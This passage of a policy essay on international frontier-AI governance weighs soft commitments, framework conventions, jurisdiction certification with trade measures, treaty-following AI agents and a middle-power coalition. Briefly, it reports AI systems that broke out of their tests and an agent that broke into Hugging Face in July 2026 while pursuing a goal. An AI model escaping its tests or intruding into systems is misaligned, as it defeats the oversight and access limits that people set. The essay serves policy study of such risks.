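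Soft commitments can become binding law, and Floridi himself concedes two cases. The EU's data protection law followed decades of non-binding frameworks, and the AI Act drew on principles from expert groups in which he took part. The Seoul commitments may be a third case. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks in May 2024, the EU's Code of Practice called for them in July 2025, and California made them compulsory that September. Some companies had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit may have reflected an existing trend more than it started one. Still, the practice was easier to legislate once companies had publicly accepted it and critics could no longer call it impossible.

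Floridi would probably answer that this hardening took place inside the EU and California, where legislatures could act, and that international bodies have no legislature. He thinks European data protection had a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, and that AI mostly lacks these. That is truer of AI in general than of frontier models. Legislators have defined frontier models by a computing threshold, and the signatories of the September call pointed to AI systems that had recently broken out of their tests. His evidence is also weaker than his argument. Studies of false alarms show that people learn to ignore warnings, but governments are different from households hearing a tornado siren. His main example, the failure of self-regulation by digital companies between 2004 and 2019, ended in strict European laws, so repeated empty promises can also persuade legislators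 to act.

The 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that fights money laundering, can influence countries even though they are not a treaty. The FATF reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of those that fall short, and banks treat customers there with more suspicion. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being placed on the FATF's "grey list" cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. None of the AI declarations provides for country reviews or published lists.

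### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments that want a treaty on frontier AI face a choice between a vague text that all can accept now and a precise one that may be out of date by the time it enters into force. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, international law scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas examine a way to avoid this choice. States would first agree a framework convention with general duties, regular meetings and a procedure for adopting further rules. Precise obligations would come in protocols, which each state would ratify separately.

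The ozone treaties are the best precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained almost no specific duties. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting the production of ozone-destroying chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined. The parties can tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind all of them without further ratification. A frontier AI protocol could update its computing threshold in the same way, which would help because a fixed number quickly goes out of date.

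Such votes do not automatically change domestic law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce pesticide limits that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed at a later meeting, because that agreement was not itself American law. Congress would need to tell an agency to follow the new thresholds, and courts might ask whether Congress can hand over that much power in advance.

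Framework conventions have a worse record on climate. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew from it. States can join a framework convention without accepting the stricter obligations in its protocols. The Council of Europe's convention could also serve as a base, since it is open to states outside Europe, but its parties would have to negotiate a frontier AI protocol from scratch.

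### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed a stronger design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would write minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify states whose laws and regulators meet them. Each state would license and supervise its own companies. International inspectors would not need to enter developers' offices, and governments could protect their secrets.

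Members would use trade measures to enforce certification. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A state might have to apply these rules to be certified, so that it could not enjoy the benefits of membership while continuing to trade with outsiders.

Aviation already works partly like this. The UN's aviation agency audits states, and the US regulator separately rates foreign regulators. After the US regulator downgraded Mexico in May 2021, no Mexican airline, however safe, could add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. This gave the Mexican industry a strong reason to press its government for reform. The Montreal Protocol also barred trade in the controlled chemicals with states that had not joined, which helps explain why no state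 stayed out for long.

The trade measures are much harder to apply to software. A customs officer can test a shipment for a banned refrigerant but cannot tell whether the designer of a car part used an uncertified model. A ban on the models themselves would be easier to enforce, at least where a company sells access from its own servers, but it would miss open-weight models.

A ban on AI imports would be safer under world trade law if it judged foreign rules by their results and let in careful companies from uncertified countries. In an earlier dispute, the United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted the aim but found the ban arbitrary, because the United States demanded essentially its own programme and rejected even turtle-safe catches from uncertified waters.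 In 2001 they upheld a revised version that accepted foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness.

The San Francisco developer might need that exception. Under Trager's proposal, the organisation would certify countries, so it would assess the United States, which has no federal frontier AI statute, rather than California. A developer that complied fully with SB 53 could lose its foreign customers because Congress had not acted. This would give it a strong motive to lobby Congress, which is how the scheme is supposed to work, but in the meantime it would be penalised for something it could not control.

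### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments use. These agents would follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that breached a designated treaty. If two rival states agreed to ban cyberattacks on each other's power grids, for example, their agents would refuse to carry out such attacks. The paper suggests this could lead states to sign agreements they now avoid because inspections to catch cheating would reveal too much.

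A designated treaty also settles whose law an agent should obey, which the general idea of law-following AI leaves open. The parties would name the text in advance, so the agent would not have to choose between the laws of Illinois and France.

The scheme would still depend on trust, because each side would have to know that the agents it examined are the ones in use and that the other government is not running different agents without the constraint. Proving this may require inspections as intrusive as those the scheme is meant to replace. Builders would also have to make the refusal reliable, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far an agent can go in pursuit of a goal.

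The paper considers two ways to settle what the treaty means. AI agents could apply the ordinary international rules on interpretation, which look at a text's normal meaning, context and purpose, or the treaty could contain special rules and create a tribunal. The second seems necessary, since agents from different developers could read the same clause differently and each government would prefer its own agent's reading.

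The paper proposes updating the existing rules on state responsibility so that, if an agent got the treaty wrong, they would attribute the act to the state that deployed it. It rejects legal personhood for agents as superfluous and possibly harmful. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those the San Francisco developer sells to businesses.

### A coalition without the United States or China

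Almost every design so far works better if the United States and China take part. The two countries dominate frontier models, computing power and applications, according to Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's effort needs both of them. Neither country signed the September call. President Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

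*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks states' nuclear material and can report violations to the UN Security Council. A body on that pattern would be weak because the United States and China could each veto action by the Council. Trager's trade measures avoid the veto because each member applies them under its own law.

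The case for a smaller group starts from market access. The EU could regulate the San Francisco developer's sales in Europe without anyone else's consent. If Canada, Australia, Singapore and others adopted the same duties, the company would lose access to more markets by refusing to comply, and each government would be less exposed to pressure than it is alone. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could admit only agents that meet certain standards. The coalition also has some influence over the chip supply, because the Netherlands, which signed the call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

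But through access to its market, the coalition can only govern what companies sell there. It could not regulate a model that a developer uses only inside its San Francisco office, and some of the most serious risks arise from such internal use. It could not recall Chinese open-weight models. A developer could also withhold its newest model, as ENISA found with Mythos 5.1, leaving the coalition's hospitals and security agencies without it. The United States could respond with tariffs.

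Past treaties give mixed evidence on whether a coalition can succeed without the largest producers. The 1997 treaty against landmines gained more than 160 parties without the United States, China and Russia, and it made the weapon disreputable well beyond its members. But those members were giving up their own mines, whereas few countries behind the September call have companies that train models near the frontier. As the threat of war grew, some members left the treaty, including Finland, one of the call's two sponsors. The ozone coalition was more successful, and it included the largest producer from the start. Its protocol could not enter into force until states responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it.

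Drafters of a frontier AI treaty would have to decide whether to copy that clause. If entry into force required states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States alone could probably block it. If it required only a number of ratifications, the treaty could take effect early but leave out the countries where most frontier development happens. Requiring only a number of ratifications seems better for incident reporting, where even a few members can learn from each other's cases, but worse for a ban on dangerous development, which would mainly bind countries that are not doing any.

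The separate initiatives are starting to converge. Ministers from Britain and Norway agreed in November to look for ways their countries' efforts could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries joined the October meeting on the call, and that experts are to study possible international mechanisms. The United States and China may still settle the most important questions between themselves. Their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns the day before the call appeared, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).
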